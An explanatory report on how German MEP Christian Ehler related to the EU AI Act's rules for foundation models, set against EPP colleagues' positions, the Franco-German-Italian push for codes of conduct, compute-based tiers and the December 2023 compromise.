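# Christian Ehler on foundation models and general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

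## How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act, and who spoke for Parliament

Christian Ehler is a German Christian Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2004. He belongs to the centre-right EPP Group (PPE in Parliament's records). The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Before it was adopted, lawmakers had to decide how to treat foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The final law covers them as general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. From 2021 to 2024, Ehler made no known statement on how the law should treat these models, though the public record shows his committee posts, the laws he negotiated, the subjects of his amendments and some of his votes.

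### Ehler's posts

Ehler works mainly on research funding and industrial policy. His profile on Parltrack, an independent site that copies Parliament's data, lists him as a full member of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) for the whole 2019–2024 term and a substitute on the Committee on Culture and Education. It lists no seat for him on AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI. According to a European Innovation Council biography, he has also been the EPP's coordinator in ITRE since 2019, and his EPP Group page gives him the same title. Coordinators manage a committee's business for their group and negotiate which group gets which report.

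He also chaired the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that he was re-elected by acclamation on 24 October 2024, so he had held the chair before that date. Eleven committees nominate the panel's 27 members. STOA (2024) describes itself as an advisory panel that gives Parliament independent scientific assessments. Its work on AI began before the 2019 term, according to its *AI-related activities* page. The panel does not amend bills, and chairing it does not give a member a seat in negotiations on them.

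The rapporteur, who leads Parliament's work on a law, holds such a seat, as do the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate it for the other groups. Parltrack lists Ehler as a rapporteur in these years for the Net-Zero Industry Act and for STEP, a platform for funding strategic technologies. Committee minutes from the European Parliament (2024) show him and José Manuel Fernandes, his co-rapporteur on STEP, reporting back to their colleagues on the negotiations. Parltrack has no such entry for him on the AI Act. Before that law reached the full Parliament, his only formal part in it was his membership of committees that gave an opinion on it.

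### A law about uses

The Commission modelled the AI Act on European product safety law, and the Act's duties depend on what an AI system is for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe four classes of use in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, for example in hiring or medical devices, carry strict duties, and most of the Act's substance concerns them. A third class requires only some transparency, and all other uses carry no specific obligations. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk, according to Kutterer (2024) in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

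This works well enough when a product has a specific purpose. A company that sells software for screening job applicants knows how it will be used and can check its training data against the people who will apply. The Commission relied on that knowledge in recital 44 of its proposal, which set standards for training data "in view of the intended purpose of the system". A large language model has no intended purpose in this sense, since the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. Gstrein and colleagues point out that a system without a specific purpose is hard to place in any one risk class.

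It is also unclear who should carry the duties. Suppose a small firm builds a hiring tool on top of another company's language model. The firm did not choose the model's training data and may have no way to inspect it, and the model's developer does not know how the model will be used. Between 2021 and 2023, the three institutions each proposed a different answer.

### Three texts

Recital 60 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal named suppliers of pre-trained models among the third parties that "should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users" and with the authorities. Kutterer finds no other duty aimed at model developers. The Commission assumed that whoever built a high-risk system would get the necessary information from its suppliers, and it mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images or text.

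The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position more than once. Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the text. France, which held the presidency next, added a new title on general-purpose AI and extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. Under the Czech presidency, the governments agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022. It kept the French approach but left the details to an implementing act, secondary rules that the Commission would adopt later. According to Kutterer, this helped the governments avoid a clash over a subject on which they increasingly disagreed. The position also let a developer escape the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

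OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the Council settled its position. By January the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament was running late on the file, which proved useful because its members could still rewrite their text to take ChatGPT into account.

Parliament's two lead committees approved that text on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, called the new duties for foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Under the Council's version, a developer's obligations depended on a possible high-risk use and on rules still to come. Parliament wrote the obligations into the law itself and attached them to the model, so they applied even before anyone had built anything with it. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German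 EPP member Axel Voss, as saying that Parliament wanted to cover the whole value chain so that developers would address flaws such as language bias early, whatever the final application.

### Article 28b, duty by duty

The duties are in Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted in June. The company or body that offers a model (its provider) must meet them before the model goes on the market. They apply whether the provider sells the model alone, builds it into a product, runs it as a service or releases it under an open-source licence. Parliament otherwise wanted to exempt most free and open-source AI components from the Act, according to its progress page for the law (European Parliament, 2023).

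The first item on the list is risk mitigation. Before and during development, the provider must identify and reduce the risks it can reasonably foresee, using methods such as involving independent experts. These include risks to people's health, safety and basic rights, and also to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It must also document the risks it could not remove. This is probably the most demanding item, and it raises the old difficulty again, since a developer cannot foresee a model's risks without foreseeing its uses.

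Under the data governance rules, providers may use only datasets that they have appropriately checked, in particular for the suitability of the sources and possible biases. They must also design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and show this through evaluation and extensive testing. A further duty on energy and waste would apply only once the relevant technical standards existed, but models must in any case be able to log their consumption.

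The documentation duty addresses the problem of the small firm with the hiring tool. Providers must write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies further down the chain can meet their own obligations, and must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. They must also register the model in an EU database and set up a quality management system, though the article lets them experiment with how they do the latter.

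Providers of models for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, have three more duties. They must follow the Act's transparency rule for systems that interact with people. They must train the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without undermining freedom of expression. They must also publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data under copyright. The last duty is hard to meet because a provider would first have to work out which of its material is under copyright, and Article 28b neither offers a method nor defines "sufficiently detailed". A compromise draft of November 2023 would instead have required a summary of the training content in general, using a template from a new AI Office.

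Parliament gave providers some help with compliance. Under the committee report that the European Parliament (2023) published in May, a model that met official European standards would count as complying with Article 28b to the extent that the standards covered that article's requirements. The AI Office would monitor foundation models and hold a regular dialogue with their developers, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary of that report. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* still called the obligations extremely far-reaching. The law firm thought that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market at once if the text were already in force. That seems too strong for an article that tells providers to take account of the state of the art and delays the energy duty. But the firm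 had a point about reach, because Article 28b has no threshold of size or capability, so a start-up's modest model would fall under the same list of duties as the largest models. The main dispute of the autumn was whether to split those duties into tiers.

### The negotiators

Parliament's committees for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and for civil liberties (LIBE) jointly led its work on the Act. IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. Deirdre Clune of Ireland negotiated for the EPP as shadow rapporteur, together with Axel Voss.

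Voss was also rapporteur for the legal affairs committee's opinion. In an opinion, a committee recommends amendments that the lead committees may take up or ignore. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian EPP member, wrote ITRE's opinion, and Marcel Kolaja of the Greens wrote the culture committee's. The environment and transport committees also gave opinions.

Maydell's opinion is the most relevant to Ehler, since ITRE was his own committee and he was her group's coordinator there. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) contains 83 amendments, which deal largely with small companies, standards, exemptions for research and "sandboxes", in which firms can test AI under a regulator's supervision. None addresses general-purpose AI. The closest is a cybersecurity amendment that mentions attacks on pre-trained components. The committee approved the opinion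 in June 2022 by 61 votes to 2, with Ehler in favour, half a year before ChatGPT and a year before Article 28b. His vote is therefore evidence that he supported Maydell's package, but not of his views on foundation models.

### How a trilogue works

Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), so neither could pass its own version alone. They settled their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. Parliament and the Council each start from the position they have adopted. Officials look for common wording at the technical level, and politicians negotiate the remaining points.

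The meetings to negotiate the AI Act began in June 2023, and the fifth was due on 6 December. In a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish presidency asked the member states' ambassadors how far they could compromise on a list of open topics, including foundation models. The presidency judged that the Council and Parliament had much the same concerns but had targeted different parts of the value chain. It proposed a merged text with limited duties for all general-purpose models and additional ones for those with "systemic risk". On the choice between two kinds of secondary legislation, it said it intended to insist on the governments' preference, then asked where they could give way. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, after a 36-hour session.

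### Influence from outside the room

A member who is not at that table has to act earlier, most visibly by submitting amendments, which any member may do in committee. The European Commission counted more than 3,000 on the rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish EPP member who was neither rapporteur nor shadow rapporteur on the Act, signed 63 of them, according to Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)*. One included a warning that overregulation would draw money away from research and into compliance. Parltrack attributes 4,341 amendments to Ehler over his career, including 74 on the Data Act and 34 on the Chips Act, but lists none on the AI Act.

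Votes are another way, first in the committees that give opinions and then in the full Parliament, which adopts its negotiating position and later accepts or rejects the final deal. They are imprecise, because a member who votes for a text of several hundred pages may still dislike particular articles in it.

That leaves the group's own meetings, where members debate their negotiators' position and a committee coordinator can expect to be heard. Groups hold these discussions in private, so only an account from someone present could show whether Ehler pressed a view on foundation models there.

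## What Ehler said and how he voted, 2021 to 2024

Ehler spoke often in Parliament in these years, but no known speech, amendment or interview of his deals with foundation models or the AI Act. The only vote he is certain to have cast on the Act is the one for ITRE's opinion in June 2022.

### Plenary debates

Parliament debated AI at least four times in this period, discussing its own AI roadmap in May 2022, the AI Act on 13 June 2023, generative AI on 13 July 2023 and the final text of the Act on 12 March 2024. None of these debates appears in Parltrack's *39 Plenary speeches of Christian EHLER*, which runs to April 2024. Most of the 39 speeches concern energy, research, industrial policy or the EU budget. The only one on a digital law is about the Data Act, on which ITRE led Parliament's work. He may have mentioned AI in passing in that debate or the one on the European innovation agenda,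 since debate titles don't show everything a speaker says.

The European Parliament debated the Act itself on 13 June 2023 and 12 March 2024. The verbatim record of the first debate contains no speech or written statement by Ehler, and neither does Parliament's record of the second.

This is weak evidence of his views, because Parliament divides most of the speaking time in a major debate among the political groups, and each group picks its speakers. For a law, the groups tend to pick members who worked on it. For the AI Act, the EPP could call on Voss, Clune and Maydell. Ehler did speak on files where he was rapporteur, such as the Net-Zero Industry Act.

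Ehler could still have filed a written statement but did not. Members who have not spoken in a debate may add one of up to 200 words to the record, but only once per plenary session, so a member with several interests has to choose. Eight members filed one after the March 2024 debate, including Marian-Jean Marinescu and Ivan Štefanec of the EPP. Only one of the eight, the Portuguese Social Democrat Carlos Zorrinho, mentioned the rules on general-purpose models. Ehler's silence is therefore unremarkable, and it is equally consistent with support for those rules, opposition to them and indifference.

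### The votes on the Act

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) records the lead committees' joint vote in May 2023. Ehler sat on neither committee, so his first chance to vote on Parliament's text came in the full Parliament on 14 June. Agence Europe reported 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. According to the minutes, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), Tudorache asked Parliament after the vote to send the text back to committee for negotiations with the Council, and Parliament agreed. A member who thought Article 28b too strict could therefore vote for the text and count on the governments to push for lighter rules.

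Members also voted that day on particular passages and proposed changes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 such votes. Ten concern Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, and others concern the high-risk rules, but none is labelled Article 28b. That article seems to have passed together with most of the committees' text. If so, even a complete list of Ehler's votes on 14 June would not show his view of Article 28b specifically.

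The final vote, on 13 March 2024, was even less specific. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, voting on the whole agreement with the Council as a single amendment. The summary accompanying Parliament's figures lists safeguards on general-purpose AI alongside limits on police use of biometric identification, bans on social scoring and a right for consumers to complain.

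Parliament held both plenary votes by roll call, so it recorded each member's choice by name, but searches did not find Ehler's entry for either vote. His group's totals cannot establish how he voted. In March 2024, 153 of the EPP's 178 members voted in favour, one voted against, four abstained and 20 did not vote. His nationality is a worse guide, since German members cast 19 of the 49 abstentions.

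The entries, if found, would be limited evidence of Ehler's views. If he voted yes both times, he backed a text that placed one list of duties on every foundation model and, nine months later, a text that kept the heavier duties for the most capable ones. That would suggest he could accept either design as part of a larger package, but not which he preferred. A no vote would be about as hard to interpret without his reasons. Members may explain their votes afterwards, in a short speech or in writing. An explanation from Ehler would be much better evidence than the vote itself, but none is known.

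### Amendments

Ehler has no listed amendments on the AI Act. An amendment is usually more informative than a vote, because it contains wording that a member wants in the law. The lack of any is also more noticeable than his silence in plenary, because amendments need no speaking time and he signs many on other laws. Parltrack counts 174 on the energy performance of buildings and 162 on the corporate due diligence directive. The legal affairs committee led Parliament's work on the due diligence directive, so he does not confine himself to ITRE's own laws.

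The most likely explanation is that he left the AI Act to colleagues, though whether he did so out of agreement, lack of time or lack of interest is unknown. A missing entry on Parltrack is not conclusive, because his profile there counts one plenary speech while the site's separate list has 39.

Two older files come closest to the subject. He signed nine amendments to a report on civil law rules for robotics, a procedure that began in 2015, and one to a 2020 report on the digital single market that also dealt with the use of AI for consumers. Neither report was a bill, and both procedures began before the Commission proposed the AI Act. He also signed 56 amendments on the copyright reform that the Commission proposed in 2016. That reform contains the EU's rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, and developers of general-purpose AI now rely on those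 rules when they collect training data. But the number of amendments does not show what he wanted changed, and he signed them years before lawmakers argued over chatbots' training data.

Ehler often signs amendments jointly, so even an AI Act amendment with his name on it might not have been his own idea. Parltrack counts 1,389 amendments that he shares with Pernille Weiss, a Danish EPP member, 1,107 with Angelika Niebler, a German one, 341 with Voss, 157 with Maydell and 10 with Clune. Voss, Maydell and Clune were the three EPP members with a formal role on the AI Act. He had worked with all of them and could have taken any concern about foundation models straight to them, but nothing shows that he did.

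### Letters, events and the press

In April 2023, a few weeks before the committee vote, a group of MEPs working on the AI Act published an open letter on very powerful AI. They called for a world summit on the subject and for principles to govern how such systems are developed and used. Ehler is not known to have signed it. The letter came from the people handling the law, so a missing signature would not show that he disagreed.

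Ehler's clearest statement in his own words from the months of the trilogues was about protecting scientists. On 18 September 2023 he presented his report on the freedom of scientific research to ITRE. According to Agence Europe's *Christian Ehler calls for European legal basis to protect freedom of research*, he told the committee that if Europe fails to protect its scientists, "we give up a fundamental part of what is Europe". He urged the Commission to propose a law on the matter. The reported remarks do not mention AI, so they do not show whether he wanted light rules on AI research.

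Views expressed at events held by STOA, the panel Ehler has chaired, are likewise not necessarily his. In November 2023, the panel published an account of an event on generative AI (STOA, 2023). One group of speakers called for regulation, investment in research and independent audits. Ivars Ijabs, a vice-chair of the panel, closed the event by stressing the need to manage risks while fostering development.

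Web searches for remarks by Ehler on AI, including later ones looking back on the Act, also found nothing. These searches are weaker evidence than the debate records, because search engines cover committee meetings and panel discussions poorly, and some of the newsletters that follow EU research policy most closely are open only to subscribers.

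## The EPP line and the dispute over tiered obligations

The EPP Group has no known position paper on foundation models, so the best guide to its line is what Clune, Voss and Maydell said while they worked on the AI Act. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, had no formal role but wrote about generative AI. Clune and Vandenkendelaere supported rules for these models, while Voss and Maydell mostly talked about the law as a whole.

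### What EPP members said

Clune spoke for the group in the European Parliament's debate of 13 June 2023, transcribed in *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). She called transparency "the absolute minimum" for foundation models. She said that people must be able to tell when a machine has made something, and that developers of large models should tell the companies that build on those models how the models were trained and developed. Because developers would owe their customers this information however the customers used the model, Clune was accepting some regulation of models themselves, not only their uses, six months before the final deal.

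She made a fuller argument in the EPP Group's *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023), a press release dated 8 December, the night of the deal. She said regulating foundation models is "not inherently anti-innovation", because clear guidelines and oversight make AI more trustworthy and so attract investment. She gave no evidence about investment, and negotiators tend to praise a deal on the night they make it. But she chose to defend the rules for foundation models in particular, after three large member states had spent a month attacking them.

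Vandenkendelaere wanted a middle category ("tussencategorie"). In his written statement on the June debate, he said that generative AI such as ChatGPT should not automatically count as high-risk but should carry extra transparency duties, with further safeguards for uses that could damage people's health or violate their rights. He was partly describing Parliament's text, and the position was not unique to the EPP. Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group told the chamber that Parliament had chosen quality standards for such AI over bans or a high-risk label. Vandenkendelaere's further safeguards depended on how people used a model, whereas the tiers negotiators later argued about depended mainly on its capability. His statement does not show what he thought of those tiers.

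Voss was the least satisfied of the four. In a June 2023 speech, he called the whole project "noch zu unausgewogen" (still too unbalanced). He said the Commission had promised both excellence and trust in its 2020 white paper on AI, but only trust was left, along with proposals often driven by fear. He wanted timely technical standards, fewer overlaps with other digital laws and cheaper compliance for small companies. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), he warned on 12 March 2024 that the EU should not become the "globale Knöllchen-Behörde", roughly the world's parking-ticket office. He asked for quick guidelines and better access to training data, including personal data. Much of this could apply to foundation models, but he did not mention them in either speech, so these remarks do not show that he opposed Article 28b.

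Maydell was even less specific. In June 2023 she warned against playing "Whac-A-Mole or regulating the next big thing" and asked for principles that would last for years. She may have been commenting on rules written in a hurry after ChatGPT, but she did not say so. In March 2024 she asked for legal certainty, international cooperation and investment.

The EPP's open break with the other groups in June 2023 was over biometric identification. It tabled amendments to let police identify people in public places in real time in exceptional cases, such as a search for a missing child or a terrorist threat. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that this caused surprise in Parliament, since the group had already won a compromise on identification after the event. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, denied any betrayal and said the group had asked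 for a separate vote on the same exceptions in committee. Most of the EPP members who spoke that day discussed biometrics, and none attacked the rules for foundation models.

Tudorache, the liberal co-rapporteur, told the chamber that there was an "overwhelming consensus" among all the groups in favour of the rules on generative AI. He was promoting his own text, and Kutterer writes that the model rules had been contentious among the parties. Still, the EPP concentrated its efforts in June on facial recognition, and the serious challenge to the model rules came later, from governments.

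### The tiered plan and its opponents

In October 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council tried to find a compromise on Article 28b's uniform duties. In a note of 17 October, the Council listed foundation models among the subjects on which the presidency wanted early feedback from governments. The presidency hoped to reach a common understanding with Parliament at the trilogue on 24 October and draft the legal text afterwards.

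The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the plan. The forum, an industry association, issued this statement with three AI companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha. The presidency proposed three tiers:

- All foundation models would carry transparency duties. Developers would document the model and its training, and test it themselves.
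- "Very capable" foundation models, which the presidency wanted to define by computing power, would carry further duties. Vetted outsiders would try to make them misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.
- General-purpose systems with very many users would form a separate tier, with thresholds based on the number of registered business or retail users.

A tiered plan spared smaller developers and put most of the burden on a few companies, most of them outside Europe. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, report that agreement on tiers seemed close after the October trilogue and that Parliament had given up its uniform rules. The presidency presented a draft on 5 November. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who would define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do it in secondary legislation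 within 18 months, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, several governments, above all France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, in particular Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral.

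On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed a two-tier approach. Every developer would have to publish a model card, a fact sheet on how its model works and what its limits are. The card might list the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A new governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Lawmakers could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, and then only after an impact assessment.

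Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, said the three-country agreement was expected to speed up the negotiations. It did not, because Parliament would not leave regulation of the models to a code. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that Benifei, Parliament's other co-rapporteur, had said on 15 November that lawmakers might break the impasse by leaving the matter to a future AI body and secondary legislation, but that this was "not the desired scenario". On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers and required model cards, but its codes were non-binding and it did not mention sanctions.

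According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators were open to a code by 27 November if it came with some basic duties, such as giving technical information to companies further down the chain. For models with systemic risks, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, but a day later its note to the ambassadors proposed two tiers of duties.

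### Models or uses

France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications. The Act's high-risk rules already cover hiring tools, for instance, so separate rules for the underlying model may add little. The three governments also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law. They had a point, since even the European AI Forum, which accepted a tiered approach, called how to evaluate foundation models and reduce their risks in a targeted way an unsolved question. A binding test that proved poor would be hard to remove.

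The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, made the opposite case in *Protect the EU AI Act*. Some flaws arise during training, before anyone has chosen a use for the model. If the training data are biased, the maker of the hiring tool can reduce the effects but cannot remove the cause, and the same flaw reaches every other product built on the model. The institute also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so it is odd to say that the model is not a product. A model that explains how to write malware can also do harm without becoming part of a high-risk system.

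The institute's criticism of codes of conduct was well founded. X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. Model cards were already common, and developers write them about their own models without an outside check. The institute overstated its case by accusing the three governments of exempting the models "entirely", because the governments wanted to make model cards compulsory. But with no sanctions at the start, a developer would have risked little by publishing a poor card.

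On balance, the argument for regulating uses is strongest where harm depends on context, as in hiring. It is much weaker for training data and built-in capabilities, which only the developer can inspect properly. Kutterer does not think covering both really breaks with the Act's approach, because a systemic risk by nature extends beyond one application.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating point operations, used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because using it doesn't require prior agreement on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, proposed initially using compute to define a small class of "frontier models" with especially strict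 duties, partly to relieve concerns about the burden on other developers.

Opponents doubted that a model's size indicates its risk. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) cautioned that thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk in such a young field. It also rejected the proposed tier for widely used systems. The European AI Forum went further and said that training compute has no bearing on a model's potential risk. It warned that lawmakers would have to update any compute threshold constantly and that companies could easily evade it. It proposed sorting models by openness instead. Developers that published their models and documentation would have no further duties, while closed models would face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

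The forum's claim of no connection is too strong, because compute affects capability, and capability affects what a model can be used for. Its worry about updates is better founded. Kutterer notes that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, and expects a fixed threshold to "decay over time". A model below the line may be as capable as an older one above it. Compute works reasonably well as a simple first filter if regulators can also look at other evidence, but it would be a poor measure of risk on its own.

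### Who bears the cost

Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors with more money, data and computing power. Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of $500 million, according to Kohn and van Neerven, a large sum for a European start-up but small compared with the resources of Google or Meta. The European AI Forum added that new duties would raise operating costs and delay products. A delay of several months could hurt a company trying to catch up more than the paperwork would.

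But if the developer does not check the model, the firms that build on it have to. The Future of Life Institute cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had raised this concern on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. Kutterer likewise thought the final rules would burden a small number of companies and benefit everyone who used their models. The three governments' model cards would have given these firms some of the information but would not have replaced the testing.

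Neither the forum nor the institute quantified these costs. The institute has the better argument about efficiency, since one developer can test a model once for thousands of customers. That does not help a European developer that has to pay for the test before it has many customers, and tiers were the obvious way to limit this problem. Aleph Alpha had signed a statement in October that did not oppose tiers in principle, so the three governments opposed tiers more strongly than one of the companies they wanted to protect.

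### The December deal

The negotiators settled on two tiers. Under the Act as adopted, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and its testing, and give companies that build on it the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

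Open-source models get a partial exception. If a developer releases a model under a free licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on its use, the developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation for authorities or the information for other companies. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory. The exception does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

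The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Kutterer reports that negotiators had discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. A common estimate of training compute is:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

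6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it, at 3.6 × 10^25. The amount of data also matters, since the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also assign a model below the threshold to the upper tier, based on criteria such as benchmark results, the type and amount of data, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The third tier in the Spanish plan thus became one of the criteria for the second.

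In the compromise, France, Germany and Italy had to accept binding duties in two tiers, though developers may use a code of practice to show compliance. Parliament gave up its demand for a general risk-reduction duty covering every foundation model. Kim Van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, said in March 2024 that she would have preferred compulsory testing for all large language models, not only the largest.

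Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Ehler beside his colleagues

Ehler's record matches his colleagues' views on only one point, which concerns AI policy in general. Voss asked for technical standards and help for small companies in both plenary debates, and Ehler had supported similar measures when he voted for Maydell's ITRE opinion.

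Ehler has made no known statement on foundation models comparable to Clune's call for transparency, her argument that rules need not hinder innovation, or Vandenkendelaere's middle category. Nor is he known to have applied Voss's complaint about over-regulation to the AI Act, though it might seem a natural position for a member who works on industrial policy.

In the dispute between the governments, Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models, but this does not show where Ehler, who is German, stood. His party was in opposition to the governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals, and he is not known to have supported or criticised the government's paper. Neither Ehler nor any of the four EPP colleagues discussed the threshold of 10^25 operations in the debates or the December press release.
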